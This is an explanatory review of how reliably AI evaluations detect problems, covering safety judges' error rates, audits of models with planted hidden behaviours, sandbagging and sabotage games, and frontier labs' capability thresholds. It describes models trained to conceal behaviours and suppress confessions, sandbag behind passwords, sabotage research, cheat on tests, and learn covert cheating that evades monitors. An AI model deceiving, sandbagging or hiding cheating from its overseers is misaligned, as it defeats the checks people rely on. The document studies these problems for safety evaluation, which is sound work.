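The confidence reports are "invalid" if one of these faults is clear even after allowing for sampling error. They are "valid" only if there is no such fault and the model withdraws wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. Most cases in between are "indeterminate".

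Of 20 models that answered 452 two-choice questions, 15 were classed as valid, four as indeterminate and one as invalid. The invalid model, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95 per cent of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was indeterminate because it made too few errors. It kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which is over the limit for blanket confidence, but the underlying rate could be as low as 80 per cent. Even a model that keeps all its wrong answers needs at least 35 of them to be certified as blanketly confident. GPT-5.4 nano crossed no threshold, but it was indeterminate because its withdrawals had no detectable link to whether its answers were right.

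With only two labels, Cacioli would have had to fail Gemini 3.1 Pro on the basis of 24 errors or pass it without evidence that its confidence was informative. The middle label means the evaluator should collect more errors, and it keeps a model from passing merely because no fault was found. Under an earlier rule, a simulated model that kept 80 per cent of its answers at random was labelled valid about half the time. Under the current rule, that falls to 2 or 3 per cent. A provisional diagnosis in sleep medicine similarly calls for another night of recording.

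The verdicts are not very stable, however. When Cacioli screened random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90 per cent of the time. The verdicts also did not carry over to another question format. When models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, while three Gemma models that had passed the keep-or-withdraw test did poorly.

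The corrections show how default answers can distort such a screen's results. The April version wrongly reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted because the software mishandled 71 questions the model had declined to answer. It filled in "keep" by default and scored the blanks as confident errors.

A bigger obstacle is that the screen needs an answer key. Evaluators have one for exam questions but not for "Do you deceive your users?" Without one, they could still check whether a model's answers are consistent, but consistency is not enough. The answers in Contreras's study passed the usual tests of internal reliability and hardly changed between runs, yet they were a poor guide to behaviour.

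### A gate that flagged nothing

An automated judge doesn't rely on the model's self-knowledge because it reads what the model did. But the ordering agent described earlier shows that an evaluation can still miss a fault its judge detected. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agent's quality gate caught roughly one recurring problem in five. The batch in which it caught 2 of 9 is too small to give a precise rate, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 6 to 55 per cent.

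Most of the loss happened after the judge had read the conversation. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. The scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use those scores, so every conversation passed. The one-in-five catch rate therefore understates how well the judge detected bugs. It is unclear how much better it would have done with a proper form, because nobody checked the 125 notes against human labels.

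The judge was better at detecting faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, than faults that appear only when a reader compares several turns. For example, if a customer says "confirm my order" after two unrelated questions, the judge has to look back three turns to identify the order.

Passing this gate is almost no evidence of quality, because conversations with and without defects get the same result (a likelihood ratio of 1). A flag rate slightly above zero is hardly more informative unless the sensitivity is known. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm and flags 0.5 per cent of responses. Then 1 per cent of responses are bad if it catches half of the bad ones, but 25 per cent are bad if it catches only one in fifty.

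*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) ran a keyword detector alongside a language-model judge. The detector missed most of the unsafe responses. It labelled under 1 per cent of all responses unsafe, a figure that on its own would have made the models look nearly harmless.

### Sensitivity and specificity of safety judges

Many papers report only how often the judge and the human labels agree. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human safety label on 269 of 300 conversations, or 90 per cent. If one conversation in ten was unsafe, a judge that called everything safe would also match about 90 per cent of the time. The reviewers also inspected the disagreements case by case, which corrects some errors but misses any that the judge and reviewer share.

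In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses. The automated judge missed 26 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent, but it divides both counts by all 270 responses. The judge missed about 13 per cent of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of the safe ones.

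In *SARSteer* (2025), annotators labelled 500 responses from five audio language models without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses they labelled unsafe, but it also flagged 43 of the 314 they labelled safe, because the topics sounded dangerous.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has far more labels (6,642), but people labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of those responses were harmful.

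| Study | Responses labelled | Share unsafe | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | Correct flags if 1% were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 72% | 87% | 87% | 94% | 6% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 37% | 98% | 86% | 81% | 7% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642, all flagged | 22% | unknown | unknown | 22% | unknown |

A flag from either of the two judges with known error rates multiplies the odds that a response is unsafe by about seven. That makes each judge about as strong a screen as the single question about acting out dreams was in its main validation study. The judges' flags were mostly correct only because unsafe responses were common in the test sets.

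Whether a judge overstates or understates a problem also depends on prevalence. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* treats its rates of unsafe behaviour as lower bounds because the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. With an error rate of 13 per cent on both safe and unsafe responses, misses outnumber false flags only when more than half the responses are unsafe. When fewer than half are unsafe, the judge overstates the problem.

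The "coin flip" in the third paper's title refers to four other safety judges, which were right only slightly more than half the time on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This result doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary transcripts, because the first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It left harmless responses that look harmful, much as a sleep clinic sees many people whose apnoea looks like RBD.

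But it is a fair test of using one judge to confirm another. If a second judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 55 per cent on such cases, its agreement would raise the chance that a flagged response is harmful only from 22 to 25 per cent. Unanimous agreement did not ensure accuracy either, because on some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost every time and were consistently wrong.

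*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance but better at spotting explicit content such as violence. The study had no human labels, so it measured how consistent the judges were, not how often they were right.

### Calibrating a judge on one model and using it on another

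Labelling is expensive, so evaluators would like to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler tested this with exam questions, where an answer key supplies the truth. Two judges read the reasoning of two models, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The results for biology were:

| Judge | Model marked | Wrong answers caught | Right answers passed |
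|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 35% | 75% |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 44% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 98% |

Both judges marked a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers wrong, but hardly any of Qwen's. Gemma 3 was about 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, yet the raw verdicts put it 12 or 13 points behind, depending on the judge. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen widened that apparent deficit to 22 or 33 points.

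Separate calibration removed the confident error, but its estimates were imprecise. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference, the alternative correction, put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, which was too high.

Shared calibration can mislead even when the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly between models. This happened in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally good but shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 6 or 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

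These were exam answers, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy on responses to harmful requests also depended on which model wrote them. When the requests were undisguised, one judge was right 45 per cent of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent on those from a larger Gemma model. Error rates do sometimes hold steady. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports that its judge was about as reliable in Chinese and in mixed-language text as in English, though the judge was compared with only one human annotator.

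The ten-item RBD questionnaire failed in much the same way in Halsband and colleagues' newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients, where its sensitivity fell by more than half but its specificity held steady. When a new model's transcripts are mostly clean, evaluators can easily check a judge by counting its false alarms, but that check would have missed the questionnaire's loss of sensitivity. To detect such a loss, they need labelled examples of the new model misbehaving, which are the hardest to find.

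### How good are the human labels?

All these error rates are measured against human labels, but people make mistakes and disagree. Their mistakes distort the error rates most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and human reviewers catch all of them but mislabel 1 per cent of the good ones. They would label 199 transcripts bad. A perfect judge would flag only the 100 that really are bad, so its measured sensitivity would be 100 out of 199, or about 50 per cent. But if the judge and the reviewers make the same mistakes, the judge will look better than it is.

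Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations with the ordering agent. They agreed on 72, but one flagged 15 conversations and the other only 9. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reviewer had overlooked.

Some responses have no clear label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters marked 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous and then settled their disagreements. Only 132 ended up labelled safe or harmful, and GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those. The researchers had chosen many of the responses because automated judges disagreed on them, so an ordinary sample would contain fewer borderline cases.

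Definitions of harm also differ. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A team that counted only usable instructions as harmful would measure different error rates for the same judge.

Errors in the human labels do not explain the worst results. If reviewers overlooked some of the ordering agent's defects, the gate missed those too, because it flagged nothing. *Coin Flip* rechecked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the labels, so labelling errors can hardly explain why 78 per cent of the first judge's flags were false. Contreras corrected the self-report correlations for noise in the human ratings, and four of the five stayed close to zero.

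Replacing human labels with a second screen would be worse. In Contreras's study, models' self-reports of how responsive they are to users correlated at 0.53 with automated judges' verdicts but only 0.18 with human ratings. An evaluator who checked the self-reports only against the judges would have thought the questionnaire worked. This was the clearest case among five traits, and the difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant.

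The objection is stronger for the better judges. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each expert called about 72 per cent of responses unsafe, they disagreed on roughly 12 per cent of them. The judge's label differed from the final human label on 13 per cent. More human labels of the same quality would not show whether the judge or the experts were wrong where their labels differed.

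## Experiments with planted behaviours: how often audits find what is there

Researchers can avoid arguments over human labels by training a known behaviour into a model and then asking an auditor to find it. Nobody can be certain whether a commercial model has a secret loyalty, but a team that has trained a model on thousands of conversations favouring one country knows the answer before the audit begins. The audit has missed a case if the auditor finds nothing, and has raised a false alarm if the auditor reports a planted behaviour in an unaltered copy. Sleep researchers can't test a questionnaire this way because they can't give volunteers RBD.

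### How AuditBench works

Earlier teams had built only a handful of such models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions.

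The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The documents contain no instructions, but a model trained on them behaves as they describe when told that it is PRISM-4.

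Asking many of the models about their planted behaviour then produced confessions, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers used an automated attacker to collect confessions, and had another model rewrite them without the admission. They trained all the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and trained half of them to avoid the original confessions as well, which suppressed confession more thoroughly. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models.

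Planting a behaviour tells researchers what an audit should find only if the planting works. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios and found that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, and these seem less dependable. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, decided in advance how clearly a planted behaviour had to show, and only seven of 13 Qwen versions passed. An auditor who reported that one of the other six lacked the behaviour might have been right.

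The auditor in AuditBench is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An automated judge counts the audit as a success if any guess correctly describes the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

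### What the auditing agent found

The agent could always chat with the target, and most sets added one tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools | Audits that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, a general auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters the target's activations | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of answers whose opening words are supplied | 51.6% |
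| Chat and batches of messages the target writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods, and they worked because a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

These percentages are sensitivities, each averaged over very different cases. With chat alone, the agent identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 audits, but the model that defers to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it identified them in 37 and 41 audits respectively. The two approaches miss different cases, so an evaluator would gain more by using both than by repeating either.

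How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered even more. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. For models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58 per cent success rate with the best tool combines more than 80 per cent on models trained on documents with an average of about 31 per cent on the rest.

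Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave unusually clear traces, so behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. The ten-item RBD questionnaire likewise missed far more of the milder cases in newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients.

The five white-box tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but made little difference on models trained on demonstrations with the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, success was three or four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone for both kinds of model.

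They did help in some individual cases. One model criticises specific laws on AI, and the agent using chat alone found this in one audit out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can label, raised that to eight. The autoencoder showed features about regulation and criticism of governments, which the agent followed up with questions. But two of the black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 audits.

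### Evidence the agent did not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two thirds of the audits where the agent had a tool for giving the target raw text to continue, it never used the tool. When it could supply the opening words of an answer, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

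Other tools distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering caused a worse problem, because it often made the target produce false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

The agent can also have the evidence and fail to interpret it correctly. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the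 agent mistook this for flattery.

An evaluator who measures a tool's accuracy in isolation will overstate what the tool adds to an audit. The food-ordering agent's quality gate similarly wasted its judge's notes. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

### What ten free guesses leave out

AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every target has a planted behaviour. The instructions tell the agent that its target has one, urge it to keep looking even when it feels certain, and discourage it from dropping weaker candidates. An agent that submits nine wrong guesses and one right one gets the same credit as an agent that submits only the right one.

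This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but it provides little evidence of how likely an accusation is to be correct. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden behaviour and that an audit catches 58 per cent of these. If it also accuses 1 per cent of clean models, 37 per cent of its accusations will be correct. If it accuses 25 per cent of clean models, only about 2 per cent will be. AuditBench gives no way to tell which rate of false accusations is more realistic. Running the same agent on unaltered models, and letting it answer that it found nothing, would measure that rate.

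The earlier audits that made planted behaviours popular also had small samples. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams discovered it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from the same year, describes an automated agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. These results are encouraging, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 19 to 99 per cent for three out of four and 35 to 93 per cent for seven out of ten.

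### Audits that include clean models

A few teams have mixed clean models in with the altered ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify the ones that underperformed.

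In a practice game with simple models, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and cleared all three clean models. For the real game, the first team gave two of the clean models odd but harmless habits. One overused double negatives, and the other sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third clean model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look bigger.

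After 160 hours, the auditors put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three models that were not sandbagging. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and judged the other to be the only model fit to deploy. The padded Llama behaved just like the ordinary copy they had for reference, but they expected a larger model to do better and found its failures suspicious. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated their confidence because the rules gave credit for a catch only if the stated confidence was 90 per cent or more.

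False positives rose from none of three clean models to all three when the clean models were more unusual. Questionnaires for REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) also produce more false positives when the controls are apnoea patients.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported a better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, without training them to hide it, and included two versions without sabotage training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The auditor was more than 97 per cent confident that each saboteur was one, and put the probability below 50 per cent for each clean model.

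The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but those flags barely changed averages taken over thousands of transcripts, many of them slightly odd. The human found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The inexpensive screen was enough to find all three only when followed by a careful second look.

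In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on records of research projects, some of which a human researcher had deliberately corrupted. The human auditors had 90 minutes for each record and help from AI tools. When one audit of a corrupted record and one of an honest record were picked at random, the corrupted record had been judged more suspicious only 59 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50. Honest research also contains errors and dead ends, which can look suspicious. The best AI auditors reached 73 or 74 per cent, but the gap between them and the human auditors could be due to chance.

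| Audit | Altered cases caught | Clean cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, practice game | 1 of 2 models | 0 of 3 models |
| Taylor and colleagues, main game | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| The same models, once auditors could train them | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Shenoy and colleagues, suspicion of 54% or more | 51% of 55 audits | 31% of 49 audits |

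A flag in the last row multiplies the odds of sabotage by only about 1.6. Shenoy and colleagues, using a similar threshold, calculate that if 1 per cent of records were corrupt, only about 1.6 per cent of flags would be correct.

The samples in the other rows are too small to give a rate. An audit that flags neither of two clean models could still have a false-positive rate as high as 78 per cent, and one that flags all three of three could have a rate as low as 37 per cent. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) has a larger sample, though for the narrower task of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its detector raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, or 25 per cent, with an interval from about 14 to 40 per cent.

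Testing clean models can also show that a promising attack is useless. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five matching models without this behaviour. They tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour without that cue, and scored 100 answers from each model for each attack. The attacks produced bad answers, but the rates for the altered and clean models were indistinguishable. If the researchers had tested only the altered models, they might have mistaken those answers for successful detections.

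### Does a white-box test deserve to be the reference standard?

White-box tests and overnight sleep recordings both measure what happens inside the subject, but evaluators have to show that a white-box measurement is relevant to the behaviour they are testing for. Sleep clinicians don't have to do this for muscle tone, because loss of muscle paralysis in REM sleep is part of the definition of RBD. The electrodes therefore measure one component of the disorder directly, although the cut-off may be debatable and the scorer may make mistakes.

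Calling a model deceptive is a claim about what it represents as true and what it is trying to make someone else believe. No accepted definition of deception mentions a pattern of activations. If a detector responds to some internal signal whenever a model lies, that is only a correlation. Using instruments gives the test no special authority, so researchers still have to check it against cases they have identified as lies by other means.

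Taylor and colleagues' auditors couldn't tell whether their deception probes were detecting deception or something that often accompanies it, so they largely ignored the best evidence they had. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and theirs were trained on activations from a model processing statements after it was told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave high scores to Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, on many tests, but they also gave high scores to double negatives in a clean model. On noughts and crosses, they tended to score Cedar as more deceptive when it played well than when it deliberately played badly.

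The best reply to this objection is that experiments could give a white-box test the status that the sleep recording has by definition. Loss of paralysis during sleep explains how a sleeper can punch. If researchers could make deception start or stop by changing an internal signal, they would have much stronger evidence than a correlation that the signal plays a similar part in deception.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Watching it succeed can't show whether its goal is to get the coin or to run right, but moving the coin can. Højmark and colleagues apply the same idea to language models by giving a model contrasting beliefs to measure how far it seeks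 reward.

Interventions can also mislead auditors. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors trained some of the models on a single correct answer and looked for a sudden improvement. This restored Cedar's full ability and exposed it as a sandbagger. But it also improved a clean model by ten percentage points on a science test, and the auditors kept suspecting that model. After the game, the researchers found that the same training would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 points, while its password raised the score by only 13, because the training taught the model something as well as revealing what it could already do.

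Kane and colleagues tried to limit that effect by adjusting only a small share of the trainable parameters, usually between 3 and 25 per cent. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measured how readily it learned the behaviour. In all five of their matched pairs, the model that already had the behaviour learned it faster. If they adjusted too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and if they adjusted too many, both learned it equally well.

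The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Adjusting 5 per cent of the model's parameters produced 64 per cent of the level that full training produced for this behaviour, but 0 per cent for recommending hard drugs or lashing out at the user. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues have not established the method's error rates.

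An intervention therefore needs to pass a test on models with no planted behaviour before auditors treat its result as definite. Honesty steering in AuditBench would fail this test because it made models confess to things they had not done. The intervention should also work on models trained in other ways. Many of the AuditBench tools stopped helping on such models.

Another way to confirm a behaviour is to reproduce it under varied conditions, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in AuditBench. They scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for bad behaviour they had not planted. In about a fifth of them, the target finished its answer and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. Nearly all of these came from models with the stronger concealment training. The researchers traced the fault to that training data, where about 11 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's.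 After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the few remaining flags were classifier errors.

The researchers saw the behaviour repeatedly, found its cause, removed the cause and watched the behaviour disappear. Few findings about a model are more definite, and this one did not require reading activations. The other unplanned behaviours in the scan appeared in less than 1 per cent of about 17,000 repeat attempts, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect they were chance outputs. That conclusion is sensible for an isolated oddity but would be riskier for sabotage, because if a model sabotaged its users' work once in 1,000 tasks, most attempts to reproduce the sabotage would also fail.

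### When a screen becomes part of training

All these error rates apply to a model that nobody has trained to pass the test. Developers want to use a screen's results to correct the behaviour it detects, but doing so can make the screen less accurate.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to show why. In the model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for appearing to complete a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly (which takes extra effort), or report that the task can't be done. A monitor catches open cheating more often than covert cheating, and the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches a cheat.

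Suppose cheating costs 0.05 and hiding it costs another 0.05, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 30 per cent of concealed cheating. On a task the agent can't solve honestly, the average payoffs are:

- open cheating: 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05
- concealed cheating: 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60
- giving up: 0

Training with this penalty pushes the agent towards concealment. In general, the penalty favours concealed over open cheating whenever the gap between the two detection rates is larger than the reward lost by hiding. With the values used here, concealed cheating remains worthwhile unless the monitor catches more than 90 per cent of it. The penalty does work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, because honest work earns more reward on them.

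If the agent still cheats in 10 per cent of tasks but now does so secretly rather than openly, the share of tasks the monitor flags falls from 9 per cent to 3 per cent, and the developer may think that cheating has fallen. Correcting the new flag rate with the old sensitivity of 90 per cent would give an estimate of 3.3 per cent, a third of the true rate.

An experiment that Hochberg cites is further evidence of this. Researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning.

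Hochberg considers two alternatives that don't necessarily favour concealment. Developers can remove the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the flaw that makes it possible, or they can reward agents for honestly reporting that a task can't be solved. But developers fix the flaws their monitors reveal, so they may leave others in place.

Hochberg also recommends an independent monitor that developers don't use for training or for choosing which version to release. In the example above, an independent monitor that caught 80 per cent of concealed cheating would flag 8 per cent of tasks while the training monitor flagged 3 per cent, and the gap would reveal the concealment. This works only if the second monitor catches what the first one misses and its false alarms are rare or well measured.

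White-box tests need the same protection. A patient who knows the questions on an RBD questionnaire can change the answers but not the muscle tone that the electrodes record, whereas training can change a model's activations as easily as its words. Taylor and colleagues note that training can teach a model to evade white-box detectors, and they barred the team that built their sandbaggers from training for this. Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs found that a probe on the trained model sometimes gave low scores even though there was a problem. Rescoring the same outputs with representations that training had not altered revealed some of these problems, but others appeared only in checks of the model's behaviour.

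## Evaluation pipelines in use: early-warning thresholds, in-depth tests and deployed monitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind screen new models with quick tests and then examine some of them more closely. Their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, such as break into computers, more than how it tends to behave. This makes it harder to tell whether a test flagged a model correctly, because capability increases gradually and the companies decide what level counts as dangerous.

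### OpenAI's thresholds, and the models below them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of skills that stand in for the dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives include attacks by expert testers, laboratory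 studies and assessments by outside organisations.

If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend "no further action". OpenAI says that periodic deep dives should validate the automated tests, but the procedure doesn't reserve any for low-scoring models. OpenAI's screen could therefore have the same verification bias as the sleep questionnaires.

OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", the machine-learning terms for positive predictive value and sensitivity, but the framework gives no figure for either. Measuring them would require models already known to have the dangerous capability, and there were few candidates in 2025. OpenAI rated the first models released under this version, o3 and o4-mini, below High in all three areas.

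OpenAI still applied the 2025 version when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By then the company was rewriting that version because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements and doesn't replace the 2025 version.

### How a model is scored against a threshold

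OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests used to screen for whether a model could help a novice with the laboratory work behind a known biological threat. OpenAI based most of the thresholds on about the 80th-percentile score in a group of experts.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
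| Errors planted in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors planted in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds with refusals counted as correct, and would have passed two without that adjustment. OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily".

Counting refusals as correct decided the result on the test of hands-on knowledge, which has 60 questions. Judging by the scores, Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or sidestepped 16. It got 86 per cent of the other 44 right, so it would probably have passed the threshold if it had answered all 60, unless the refused questions were much harder. The adjustment makes the screen more sensitive and less specific, which is sensible for a first stage.

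The thresholds have a weaker basis than the cut-offs for muscle activity in sleep. Researchers chose the 27 per cent cut-off by comparing people with and without REM sleep behaviour disorder. OpenAI's thresholds compare a model with human experts, and nobody has shown that they separate models that give novices dangerous help from models that do not. Some expert groups were also small. The threshold for unpublished protocols comes from 12 people, so it is roughly the third-best score. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with novices could change its conclusion about Astra.

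For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four harder tests, such as predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. It set three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says that setting them is difficult. Astra passed none of the four tests. It came closest on predicting whether variants of a virus shell would package properly, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60.

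In AI self-improvement, Astra solved 78 per cent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research. This was below the threshold for High, and OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached that level. The system card describes five automated evaluations in this area but, unlike in biology and cybersecurity, no expert-led or outside assessment. A two-stage design leaves negative results like this one unchecked.

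### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The company tests models with "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold for each critical level. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

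The alert is meant to go off early, so a model that triggers it but proves to be below the critical level is not a false positive in the usual sense. The alert resembles a test for people who have lost some of the muscle paralysis of REM sleep but don't yet act out their dreams.

After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with internal and outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but it may instead move the alert threshold if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. For later versions of a model, the company first looks at the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may run a light version of the early warning tests before deciding whether a full assessment is necessary.

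Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to the model card passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Google did extra testing because the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached that threshold. The new model was more capable, but it "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the CCL", the critical capability level. Uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway. In sleep medicine's terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a probable case that closer examination did not confirm.

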